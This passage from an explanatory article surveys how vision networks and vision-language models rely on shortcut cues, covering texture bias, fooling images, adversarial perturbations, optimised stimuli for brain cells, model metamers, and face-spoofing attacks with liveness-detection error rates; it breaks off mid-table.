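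Another weakness of the usual score for shape bias is that it is only a ratio. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that identifies the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent, which gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80 and 20 percent. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet networks choose from all their categories, the answers matched the shape in only 4 percent of the original conflict pictures and the texture in 21 percent, so most answers matched neither.

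The conflict pictures show that texture can outweigh shape in these networks, but they are a poor measure of how much the networks depend on texture in ordinary photographs.

### Recognising objects from loose patches

Texture and small-scale shape are both local, meaning that a network can find them without seeing the whole object. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far local features alone can go. They built networks called BagNets, which work in three steps:

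1. The network examines small overlapping patches of the picture, each 33 pixels wide in one version.
2. It gives every patch a score for each of the 1,000 categories, without using the rest of the picture.
3. It averages the scores over all the patches and chooses the category with the highest average.

Each patch covers about 2 percent of a standard picture, and the patches' positions don't affect the answer. The network's five best guesses still included the correct category for 87.6 percent of pictures, compared with about 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A BagNet with patches only 17 pixels wide reached 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet.

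Some of the most useful patches didn't show the object at all. Human fingers against a greenish background were one cue for a tench, a large fish, because photographs of tench often show people holding up their catch. But the BagNets didn't use every background cue, and largely ignored the forest behind a deer, for example.

Because a BagNet adds up local evidence, five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete one. The wheels would be a supernormal stimulus, but Brendel and Bethge inferred this from how the model works and didn't report testing it.

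The success of BagNets shows that local features are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but other networks may also use relationships between distant parts of a picture. Brendel and Bethge tested this by covering parts of pictures separately and together. In VGG-16, covering parts more than about 30 pixels apart had almost independent effects on the network's output, as it would in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more.

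### Confidence in meaningless pixels

A network *overinterprets* a picture if it finds strong evidence for a category in parts that mean nothing to people. Carter and colleagues showed that their small networks could classify pictures from 5 percent of the pixels. They found the same problem in Inception v3, a larger network trained on ImageNet. On average, it needed only about 9 percent of a picture's pixels to be at least 90 percent confident. Many of these pixels were near the edges. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

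Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the 5 percent remnants of the small pictures. One of these, a ResNet18, classified the remnants of test pictures with 95.0 percent accuracy, almost the same as a network trained and tested on full pictures. When they kept a random 5 percent of the pixels instead, accuracy was 51 percent.

They concluded that the remnants contain real patterns that hold across the whole collection. But they had selected the pixels using another network's prediction for the full picture, so the positions of the remaining pixels could have revealed part of that prediction. The random pixels don't control for this.

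Of these experiments, the overinterpretation study comes closest to showing that a network responds more strongly to a cue than to the full input. The texture experiment set one cue against another, and the BagNet experiment showed that local cues can be sufficient. Carter and colleagues compared the cue directly with the complete picture. ResNet18's average confidence was 1.6 percentage points higher for the cue, and ResNet20's was 3.5 points higher.

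A likely reason is that the selection method tended to remove pixels that had counted as evidence against the category. The effect is small, and the remaining pixels contain no exaggerated feature, unlike the striped rod that attracts gull chicks.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

*Vision-language models*, such as LLaVA-1.5, are programs that answer questions about pictures. Researchers often test them with counterfactual pictures, in which they have changed one familiar detail. If a model still gives the familiar answer, it has probably relied on what usually goes with the object.

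*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as five-legged dogs and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models were right every time about the unaltered subjects but averaged 17 percent on the altered pictures, where about three quarters of all their answers fit the familiar version. They counted the legs of three-legged birds correctly only 1 percent of the time. Hiding the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the surroundings contributed to the errors.

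The effect depends on the task. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93 percent on original pictures to 15 percent on altered ones, but its accuracy on industrial pictures rose from 73 to 85 percent.

Models released in 2026 still make such errors. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from objects in real photographs and asked nine widely used models whether the part was visible. They ran the tests in October 2026 and did not include the most capable models available by the end of the year.

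| | Original photographs correct | Missing part noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 47% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96% | 40% |
| People | 100% | 98% |

These four models include the best and the worst of the nine. People scored as high as they did partly because Luo and colleagues kept only photographs that most of their three annotators had judged correctly. Even so, the models made the errors one would expect if they used the rest of the bicycle as a proxy for its handlebar.

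A model may contain information about the missing part but fail to use it. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The classifier separated edited from original photographs better than the model's own answers did, but it may have detected traces of the editing instead of the missing part.

Unusual textures and settings also cause errors. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested six models on cases such as a ceramic mug with a furry surface and a laboratory with a toaster in place of a microscope. The models answered all four questions correctly in 28 to 52 percent of the texture cases and at most 10 percent of the setting cases. These scores don't measure how often models fail in general, because Lan and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong.

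Vision-language models don't all favour the same cues. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined two or three objects in one picture, each represented by a different cue. When the name of one object was written across a picture of another, Gemma-4-12B chose the pictured object 93 percent of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 57 percent and people 67.5 percent. When one object appeared only in coarse detail and another only in fine detail, people chose the coarse one 79.5 percent of the time and Gemma-4-12B 44 percent.

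Making models larger doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that, like CLIP, match pictures with descriptions. In one test, the models had to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object could both be misleading. For example, a pickup truck might appear on a city street beside a traffic light.

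Sarridis and colleagues scored each model on the combination of car, background and object it handled worst. Model size correlated with accuracy on ImageNet (0.68) but hardly at all on the car test (0.05). Two models that scored about 83 percent on ImageNet scored 86 and 31 percent on their worst combinations. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the model that scored 31 percent was probably following a misleading cue.

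### Six models of face perception

Models that learn different things can also give similar answers on ordinary pictures of faces. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with the judgments of 864 people. All six had the same basic design but different training:

- Two learned to identify individuals, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces.
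- Two learned to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces, again one from photographs and the other from generated faces.
- One learned to work out the shape, surface, pose and lighting used to generate a face.
- One learned to classify ordinary objects.

Each person saw sets of six pairs of faces and arranged the pairs by how different the two faces looked. Guo and colleagues then checked how well each network predicted the order. They found no reliable difference between any two networks when they used randomly chosen generated faces seen from the front. They found clear differences when they computed pairs of faces about which the networks disagreed. The networks trained to identify or reconstruct generated faces did worse than the other four.

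Varying the pose or using more realistic faces also revealed differences between the networks, even with randomly chosen pairs. Across all conditions, three networks did best and were statistically tied: the one that inferred how a face was generated, the one that identified people from photographs, and the one that classified objects. The best network varied with the type of face. All six scored below the maximum possible given how much people disagree with one another.

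The three leading networks had all learned to discount irrelevant differences between pictures, which suggests that human face perception does this too. But the study trained only one kind of network for each task, so some of the differences between the networks may come from details of the training. It also measured how similar faces look, so it doesn't show which cues people use to detect a face.

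### When is it wrong to use the grass?

Grass is evidence for a cow, and a good detector should use it in some cases. Suppose 10 percent of the photographs in a collection show cows, and grass appears in 90 percent of the cow photographs and 30 percent of the others. Grass is then three times as common in the cow photographs as in the others, and a background without grass is one-seventh as common. If shape and background are independent within each group, the detector can multiply the initial odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio for each.

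| Photograph | Ratio for shape | Ratio for background | Probability of a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cow on grass | 1,000 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Clear cow on sand | 1,000 | 1/7 | 94% |
| Distant animal on grass | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| Distant animal on sand | 20 | 1/7 | 24% |
| Empty field | 0.01 | 3 | 0.3% |

This detector uses grass to help with doubtful cases, but it still recognises a clear cow on sand and doesn't report one in an empty field. By contrast, Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 article cites a network that described a green, hilly landscape with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they cope much better than such networks when those surroundings are missing.

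Even the sensible detector, which was right to use grass as evidence in the original photographs, can be wrong in a new place. On a coast where sand is equally common in photographs with and without cows, the background doesn't help to tell whether a cow is present. If cows are as common there as in the original collection, the detector should give a 69 percent probability that the distant animal is a cow, but it still gives 24 percent.

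Whether a rule is a fault also depends on what the designer wants. A program meant to find pasture from the air should respond to grass whether or not there are cows on it. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Gavrikov and colleagues argue that a bias is good or bad only for a given task. Reading text in a picture is useful for understanding documents but can mislead a model that has to name the object behind the text.

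This doesn't make the label arbitrary, because once the designer has specified the task and the conditions of use, experiments can show whether a rule fails under those conditions. But designers rarely specify every condition in advance, and many realize only after the program has missed a cow on a beach that they wanted it to recognize cows there.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to make the unwanted cue useless during training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs classified images by shape rather than texture far more often, and was more accurate on images with almost every kind of damage except blur. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs. The right category was among its top five guesses 82.6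 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent after training on ordinary photographs. Training on both repainted and ordinary photographs, then briefly on ordinary ones alone, raised this to 93.3 percent.

It is less certain that the network learned to recognize shapes better. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background of the conflict pictures raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. A network can therefore get a higher shape score because texture affects it less, even if it is no better at recognizing shapes.

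Other remedies change the training more broadly. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guiding training with language shifted networks from texture towards shape. Burgert and colleagues' newer version of ResNet-50 had the same design as the older one but a more modern training procedure. Modern training didn't help every network, since some recent designs still depended heavily on small-scale shape.

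Better data can help too. In Sarridis and colleagues' car test, models trained on a filtered collection of about 2 billion pictures did much better than those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The results are averages over different models, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. Carter and colleagues averaged the outputs of five separately trained networks, which tends to cancel cues that only one of them uses. The gain was small, and averaging can't remove a cue that all the networks share.

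Training against one shortcut may not affect others. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small vision-language models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals. The models improved on Vo and colleagues' pictures of animals with extra legs, but their gains on the other altered objects were much smaller and less consistent.

The easiest remedy for a trained model is to say in the question which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues found that this worked almost perfectly for written words and for the left or right side of a picture, but poorly for foreground versus background. For cues like foreground and background, they trained a few extra inputs, called steering tokens, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

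| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted training pictures (Geirhos and colleagues) | Choosing shape over texture | 22% | 81% |
| Newer training procedure (Burgert and colleagues) | Accuracy kept after shuffling 36 tiles | 28% | 62% |
| Filtered training data (Sarridis and colleagues) | Accuracy on the worst combination in the car test | 54% | 79% |
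| Averaging five networks (Carter and colleagues) | Accuracy on damaged pictures | 75% | 77% |
| Practice at counting legs (*Beyond Perception Errors*) | Accuracy on animals with extra legs | 0% | 22–35% |
| Steering tokens (Gavrikov and colleagues) | Following the requested cue (foreground or background, coarse or fine detail) | at most 68% (wording alone) | 87–99% |

The percentages measure different things, so the table can't show which remedy is best. Repainting, leg counting and steering tokens require the builders to know which cue is causing trouble. Filtering data and averaging networks don't, but neither guarantees that a particular shortcut will disappear. Builders therefore need to test a model on pictures that show the target category without the likely cues, or the cues without the category, and to repeat those tests when they use the model somewhere new.

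## Images built to maximise a response

Researchers can remove or isolate only the cues they think of. A program can search for others by changing an image in small steps and keeping the changes that make a network or a brain cell respond more strongly. The resulting image, called an *optimised stimulus*, can produce a stronger response than natural pictures do, even if people can't recognise anything in it.

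### Climbing the gradient

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the pictures alone. *Gradient ascent* on an image changes the picture and leaves the weights alone. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, the program usually starts from random noise. It then

1. runs the image through the network and reads off a score, such as the activity of one unit or the score for "dog",
2. works backwards through the layers to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter,
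3. brightens the pixels that would raise the score and darkens those that would lower it, and
4. repeats the process with the new image.

The numbers from the second step are called slopes, and together they make up the gradient. Suppose that one pixel has a slope of 0.5 and another a slope of −0.2, and that the program multiplies each slope by 0.1 to decide how much to change that pixel. The first pixel becomes 0.05 brighter and the second 0.02 darker, which raises the score by about 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.029. This increase is small, but a picture has tens of thousands of pixels and the program may take thousands of steps. It has to recalculate the slopes at each step because they are accurate only for images close to the current one.

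Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly. *Feature Visualization* suggests that this noise comes partly from the network's design. Many networks skip positions or merge neighbouring values between layers, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern.

Researchers use three main kinds of constraint to get clearer images:

- **Smoothness.** The program blurs the image at each step or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes noise, but it also weakens real edges.
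- **Small random movements.** The program shifts, turns or resizes the image slightly before each step, so that patterns that work in only one exact position don't survive.
- **An image generator.** This is a separate network that has learned to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The program adjusts the list instead of the pixels.

Generators produce the most realistic images, but they make it hard to tell which features come from the network under study. A generator trained mainly on faces could produce a face even for a unit that responds only slightly more to faces than to other images.

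A single optimised image can also mislead. In *Feature Visualization*, one unit's image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the program had to produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, but all had a furry texture. Photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

The same kind of search can produce several kinds of image, depending on where it starts and what it aims for.

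| Kind of image | Usual starting point | Aim | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | Noise or a simple pattern | A confident label from a network | None |
| Adversarial perturbation | A photograph | A different label | Very small |
| Optimised stimulus for a brain cell | Noise or a generator's picture | As much firing as possible | Often smoothness or a generator |
| Model metamer | Noise | The same activity in a network as a natural picture produces | None |

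### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with great confidence. They mostly used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to images, keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats. The search needs only each image's score, not the slopes that show how changing each pixel would affect it.

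They mainly targeted a version of AlexNet trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The first search changed individual pixels and produced images like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the network's median confidence across the categories was only 22 percent, although it reached at least 99 percent for 45 of them. A second search changed a small program that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, a method that favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence was 88 percent, similar to that for natural photographs. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence.

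These results show that a few cues can be enough for a confident answer, but not that the images were supernormal stimuli. The network was also very confident about many real photographs, and confidence can't go above 100 percent.

Many of the patterned images contained a cue that people could identify once they knew the label, such as orange on blue for "starfish" or red stitching on white for "baseball". Patterns often appeared many times, and in many images, removing some of the copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. Brendel and Bethge similarly expected extra bicycle wheels to raise their BagNets' confidence that an image showed a bicycle.

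Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these images exist because a classifier learns only the boundaries between categories. The network has to give every possible image some label, so the region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy. The network can therefore be confident about an image that is unlike any photograph, because the image lies far from the nearest boundary. A model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur could be less confident about such images.

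Different networks responded to some of the same cues. A second network with the same design but different starting weights gave about 64 percent of the images the same label as the first. The two networks agreed on a label with more than 99 percent confidence each for only about 6 percent of the images.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the ImageNet network with an extra category for fooling images. The network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88 to 12 percent. However, it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of drawing program into the extra category, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not protect a network that read handwritten digits.

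### Images for brain cells

Researchers can't calculate a gradient through a living brain, but they can use an evolutionary search. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) combines such a search with an image generator. The program shows pictures to a macaque, records how strongly a cell fires, and uses the most effective pictures to make the next set. Ponce and colleagues had already evolved images for visual neurons with a generator in 2019.

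Another method is to train a network to predict a cell's responses to ordinary pictures, use gradient ascent to create images that raise the predicted response, and show those images to the same cell. This avoids having to guess what the cell responds to, which is difficult because, as *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* points out, a single cell might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

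Optimised images can make real brain cells fire more than natural images do. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) summarise two experiments from 2019 in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. Bashivan and colleagues produced images that activated chosen cells more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic pictures did, and other images that activated one cell strongly, largely without activating the others they were recording. Walker and colleagues made images for cells in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process visual information. These images often produced more firing than the best striped patches, the standard stimulus for cells there.

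A later mouse experiment, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used the same method to study which differences between images a cell ignores. The researchers trained networks to predict cells' responses to 5,100 natural images, used them to synthesise new images, and showed these to the same cells.

Unlike a classifier's confidence, a cell's firing rate can show that an image is supernormal. Bashivan and colleagues' images excited cells more than the naturalistic pictures in their experiment did, but a larger set might contain a picture that works better. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* partly addressed this by using models of macaque cells to rank more than a million naturalistic images. It also synthesised the images that the models predicted would excite each cell most and least.

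### A predicted response in the fusiform face area

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied gradient ascent to TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain. The model predicts the fMRI signal at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the internal activity of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. They searched for a still image that would raise the predicted signal in the fusiform face area more than in the rest of the cortex. They used grey images with little fine detail and ran the search five times, with 3,000 steps each time.

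| Image | Predicted activation of the fusiform face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

These numbers are a model's predictions. Bladon and Bent didn't show the images to anyone in a scanner, so the experiment doesn't establish that the optimised image would activate a real fusiform face area more than a photograph does.

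The comparison is also weaker than the fourfold difference suggests. It included only one photograph and one drawing, whereas the optimised image was the best result of five long searches. A fairer comparison would use the best of several thousand photographs. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts, because zero is the average signal. The optimised image scored 3.6 times as high as the photograph when both were measured from the value for random noise.

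All five searches produced parts of faces, such as eye-like areas, nose ridges and the outlines of mouths. This suggests that TRIBE v2 has learned that the brain region responds to faces. But the highest-scoring image was not clearly the most face-like. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the prediction rose only to 0.343, and a fine pink and teal texture appeared over the face. They attribute part of that score to the texture.

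Models like this can also be unreliable for unfamiliar kinds of image. Yuan and colleagues fitted networks to the responses of monkeys' cells and found that the predictions were much worse for categories of picture left out of the fitting. TRIBE v2 learned to predict brain activity from videos that contain nothing like an optimised image, so its prediction for such an image may be far off.

### Small perturbations: bugs or features?

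To make an adversarial perturbation, a program starts with a photograph and adjusts its pixels in steps to make the model more likely to give a chosen wrong label. After each step, it cuts back any change that exceeds a fixed limit, such as 8 of the 255 brightness levels for each pixel. In the imaginary face detector with 10,000 weak cues, tiny shifts like these added up to a large change in the score.

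Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that trained networks do use such cues, because the cues help them classify ordinary pictures. They call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the right answer, and *robust* if it remains useful after an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change to every picture. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model were useful but not robust, because small shifts could make them point to the wrong category.

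They tested the argument with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and chose another category, such as cat.
2. They added a small perturbation that made a trained network answer "cat".
3. They changed the photograph's label to "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

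The new network was 63.3 percent accurate when the wrong categories were random, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent after normal training. This suggests that the perturbations were not meaningless quirks of the first network, since the new one learned something useful from them. In a stricter version, images from each category always got the same wrong label, so the visible dog became a cue for "cat". Relying on that cue would lead to wrong answers in the test, but the new network was still 43.7 percent accurate.

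This could also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both would have learned the same cues. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original perturbations most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

In one of several replies, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that perturbations can also contain faint traces of robust features. In the version with random categories, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy. The stricter version largely avoids this problem, because its robust features point to the wrong answer.

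Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that exploited quirks of a single network, fooling it while ten others with the same design still gave the right answer. They fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, whereas ordinary perturbations fooled the new network 52.1 percent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the stricter training experiment with these single-network perturbations, the resulting network was only 2.5 percent accurate on ordinary photographs.

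Nakkiran also showed that such quirks can appear when the data contain only a robust cue. The task was to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10 percent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large changes to the pixels. A network was still robust after one pass through the training pictures, but once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, it gave the wrong answer after changes about 90 times smaller than those the simple classifier could withstand.

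In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some perturbations are quirks. They argued that removing them would not be enough, because networks would still rely on useful cues that small changes can reverse. The training experiment supports this narrower claim well.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later found that the cues were of little help to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. They therefore regard the cues as shortcuts specific to one way of training. The cues may also sometimes be meaningful to people, since *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations naturally contain features that people can identify.

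Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often each kind of perturbation occurs. They trained four more copies of a network from different starting weights and checked how much a perturbation changed the copies' answers. A perturbation that changed the answers a lot had probably altered a cue that all the copies used, while one that hardly changed them exploited a quirk of the original network.

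When only very small changes were allowed, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations were quirks of a single network, but with larger changes most of them altered shared cues. After small random shifts, rotations and colour changes, only 4 percent of the perturbations designed to fool a single network still produced the intended wrong label, compared with 95 percent of ordinary perturbations.

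The most common defence is *adversarial training*, which means training a network on perturbed pictures with the right labels. Crawford and colleagues found that this protected networks from quirks and that reversing the shared cues then required larger changes. The protection was far from complete, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures was 61.6 percent when each pixel could change by 8 levels. Ilyas and colleagues had also obtained some robustness by editing the training pictures to contain mainly robust features, but when Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment, accuracy under the same attack was only 2.0 percent. They tested small classifiers, so their results don't show how well the large vision-language models of 2026 resist perturbations.

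### Can similar images deceive people?

Yuan and colleagues tried to make "deceptive images" for monkeys and people. They changed human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look human, and blotchy noise to look like a human face. Their methods included blending in a real picture from the target category, computing perturbations for a group of 14 networks, and using gradient descent on a model of 22 cells from a monkey's face patches.

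Researchers recorded from face patches in two monkeys and used a classifier to infer a category from the cells' activity. People had at least a second to look at each picture before choosing a category. The table shows how often the best method succeeded with the largest change.

| Change | Monkeys' cells | People |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% |
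| Noise to human face | 91% | 94% |

The 69 percent figure is hard to interpret, because blurring and other untargeted damage also made the cells' activity look like a response to human faces. In the other cases, targeted changes worked better than untargeted damage. Among the images meant to turn human faces into monkey faces, those produced by the model of monkey cells deceived people most often.

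People needed much larger changes than networks did. To make people see a human face as a monkey half the time, Yuan and colleagues had to change the pixels by an average squared difference of 750, or about 27 of the 255 brightness levels. The networks needed only 2.1, or about 1.4 levels. Yuan and colleagues describe the networks' threshold as over 100 times lower, but that ratio uses squared differences, and in brightness levels the threshold was about 19 times lower. Some of the difference may also come from how the changes were found, since a program can calculate a network's gradient exactly but has only a rough model of a person.

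The result was reversed for noise. Yuan and colleagues estimated that people needed a change of only about 8 levels to report a face half the time, whereas the networks needed about 73. The tasks were not equally hard, because people only had to say whether there was a face, while the networks had to rank "human face" above 1,000 other categories. Still, the result fits people's readiness to see faces in random patterns.

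The most successful method for noise was to blend in a real face, so a person who reports a face in such a picture is not clearly mistaken. This makes the images different from the perturbations that fool networks. The perturbations computed for the 14 networks had almost no effect on the monkeys' cells and generally little on people.

### Guessing the machine's answer

People may still respond to some of the same cues as networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the patterned fooling images and asked them to guess which of two labels a network had chosen for each. They guessed correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

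To test whether people had only matched colours, choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob, Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the same blob. People still tended to prefer the network's first choice for 71 percent of the images. When another group could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63 percent of the images, compared with about 10 percent by chance. The results were similar when people had to label the images themselves instead of guessing the network's answer.

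*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this interpretation. It found that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the limited choice of labels. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images, labels and methods.

The two sets of results are compatible if fooling images contain a few cues that people can notice but would not normally take as evidence of an object. An orange shape on blue fits "starfish" better than "baseball", but few people would say they see a starfish.

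Small perturbations to an image can also influence people slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw pictures very briefly and in one test had to choose between two wrong categories. Perturbations computed for neural networks made people more likely to choose the category the perturbation was designed to suggest. The bias was reliable only when people answered quickly. According to Yuan and colleagues, the viewing conditions were so difficult that people were only about 65 percent accurate on unaltered pictures, where chance was 50 percent.

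In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also report that these perturbations influence people, though this is not the same as fooling them completely. A perturbation can make a network confidently label an elephant as a clock, but Veerabadran and colleagues note that a person might well dismiss the change as a harmless flaw in the image.

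### Model metamers

Fooling images can push a network's activity far beyond its usual range, so they may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary pictures. *Model metamers* avoid this problem. They are images that differ from a natural picture but produce almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network. Similarly, metamers in colour vision are physically different lights that look the same to people.

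In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with noise and adjusted it until it produced the same activity in the chosen layer as the original picture. All later layers then matched too, so the network gave the metamer and the original the same label. In one experiment, 22 people sorted natural pictures and metamers into 16 categories. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore when recognising objects, the participants should have recognised the metamers as easily as the natural pictures.

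People often recognised metamers from early layers but usually could not recognise those from late layers, although the networks still labelled them correctly. The same happened with speech-recognition networks and networks trained without labels. Networks trained on much larger sets of pictures, including versions of CLIP, also produced late-layer metamers that people found harder to recognise than natural pictures.

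Networks also often failed to recognise one another's metamers. When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks tended to fail too. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that its task does not require it to ignore.

Feather and colleagues made the metamers easier to recognise by changing the networks' training or design. But in every network they tested, people still recognised metamers from late layers much less well than natural pictures. Some of these changes did not make the networks more resistant to adversarial perturbations.

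## Spoofing: presenting the cue without the thing

Researchers built fooling images to learn how classifiers work, but other people have something to gain from fooling one. To get into someone else's bank account, a person may hold up a photograph of the account's owner when the bank's app requires a selfie. This is a *spoof*, a cue deliberately presented without a member of the target category. A wall socket that looks like a face is not a spoof, because nobody designed it to pass for one. Animals that mimic others don't intend to deceive, but natural selection can shape their appearance as if they did.

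### Imitation, evasion and distraction

*Imitation* shows the cue without the target. The mimic octopus copies the banded pattern of a sea snake but not its shape. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) gave a photograph of a mimic octopus to the image classifier ResNet50, which labelled it a sea snake.

*Evasion* means hiding the cue while the target is present. For example, a gambler banned from a casino might cover part of his face so that its cameras don't recognise him.

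*Distraction* adds a stronger cue while leaving the target's own cues in place. Small eyespots near the edge of a butterfly's wing may draw a bird's attack away from the body. Several experiments with birds found no such effect, but *Marginal Eyespots on Butterfly Wings Deflect Bird Attacks Under Low Light Intensities* found one in dim light rich in ultraviolet.

Imitation works best when the copied cue is enough on its own to trigger the response, and evasion works best when the hidden cue is the one that most influences it. Distraction requires neither condition, only that the rival cue outweighs the real ones.

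### Why a photograph can pass as a person

A face recognition program turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored list. A good photograph sends nearly the same pattern of light to the camera as the person would, so the lists match. The program identifies the face correctly, but a bank using it also needs to know whether the person is there. Better recognition doesn't solve this problem, and may even make the program more likely to accept a poor photograph.

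A screen can add movement, such as blinking, and a mask can add depth. Engineers call all of these *presentation attacks*, because the attacker presents something to the camera. Programs try to catch them with *presentation attack detection*, often called liveness detection. Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium* cites a forecast of more than 50 billion face liveness checks a year by 2027.

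*Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that attackers often work from home, where they can easily try again. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 18 percent chance of at least one success. Repeating the same attempt helps less, because a detector that rejects a photograph once will probably reject it again, but the attacker can change the photograph or the lighting.

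### Two error rates

A liveness detector can accept an attack, which lets fraud through, or reject a genuine user, which causes inconvenience. Changing the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

The US standards institute NIST measured both in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). It tested 82 programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. All the programs used only software and were passive, meaning they judged a finished picture or video without asking the person to do anything.

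The trade-off can be steep. When the program cyberlink-002 was set to reject 1 percent of genuine faces, it accepted 18 percent of attacks of one kind. Lowering that to 1 percent meant rejecting 21 percent of genuine faces. A bank might choose the stricter setting, while an airport with long queues might prefer the looser one.

The table gives the percentage of impersonation attacks that programs accepted when they rejected 1 percent of genuine faces. NIST kept some of the attacks secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

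| Attack | Best program for that attack | idrnd-001 | kakao-001 |
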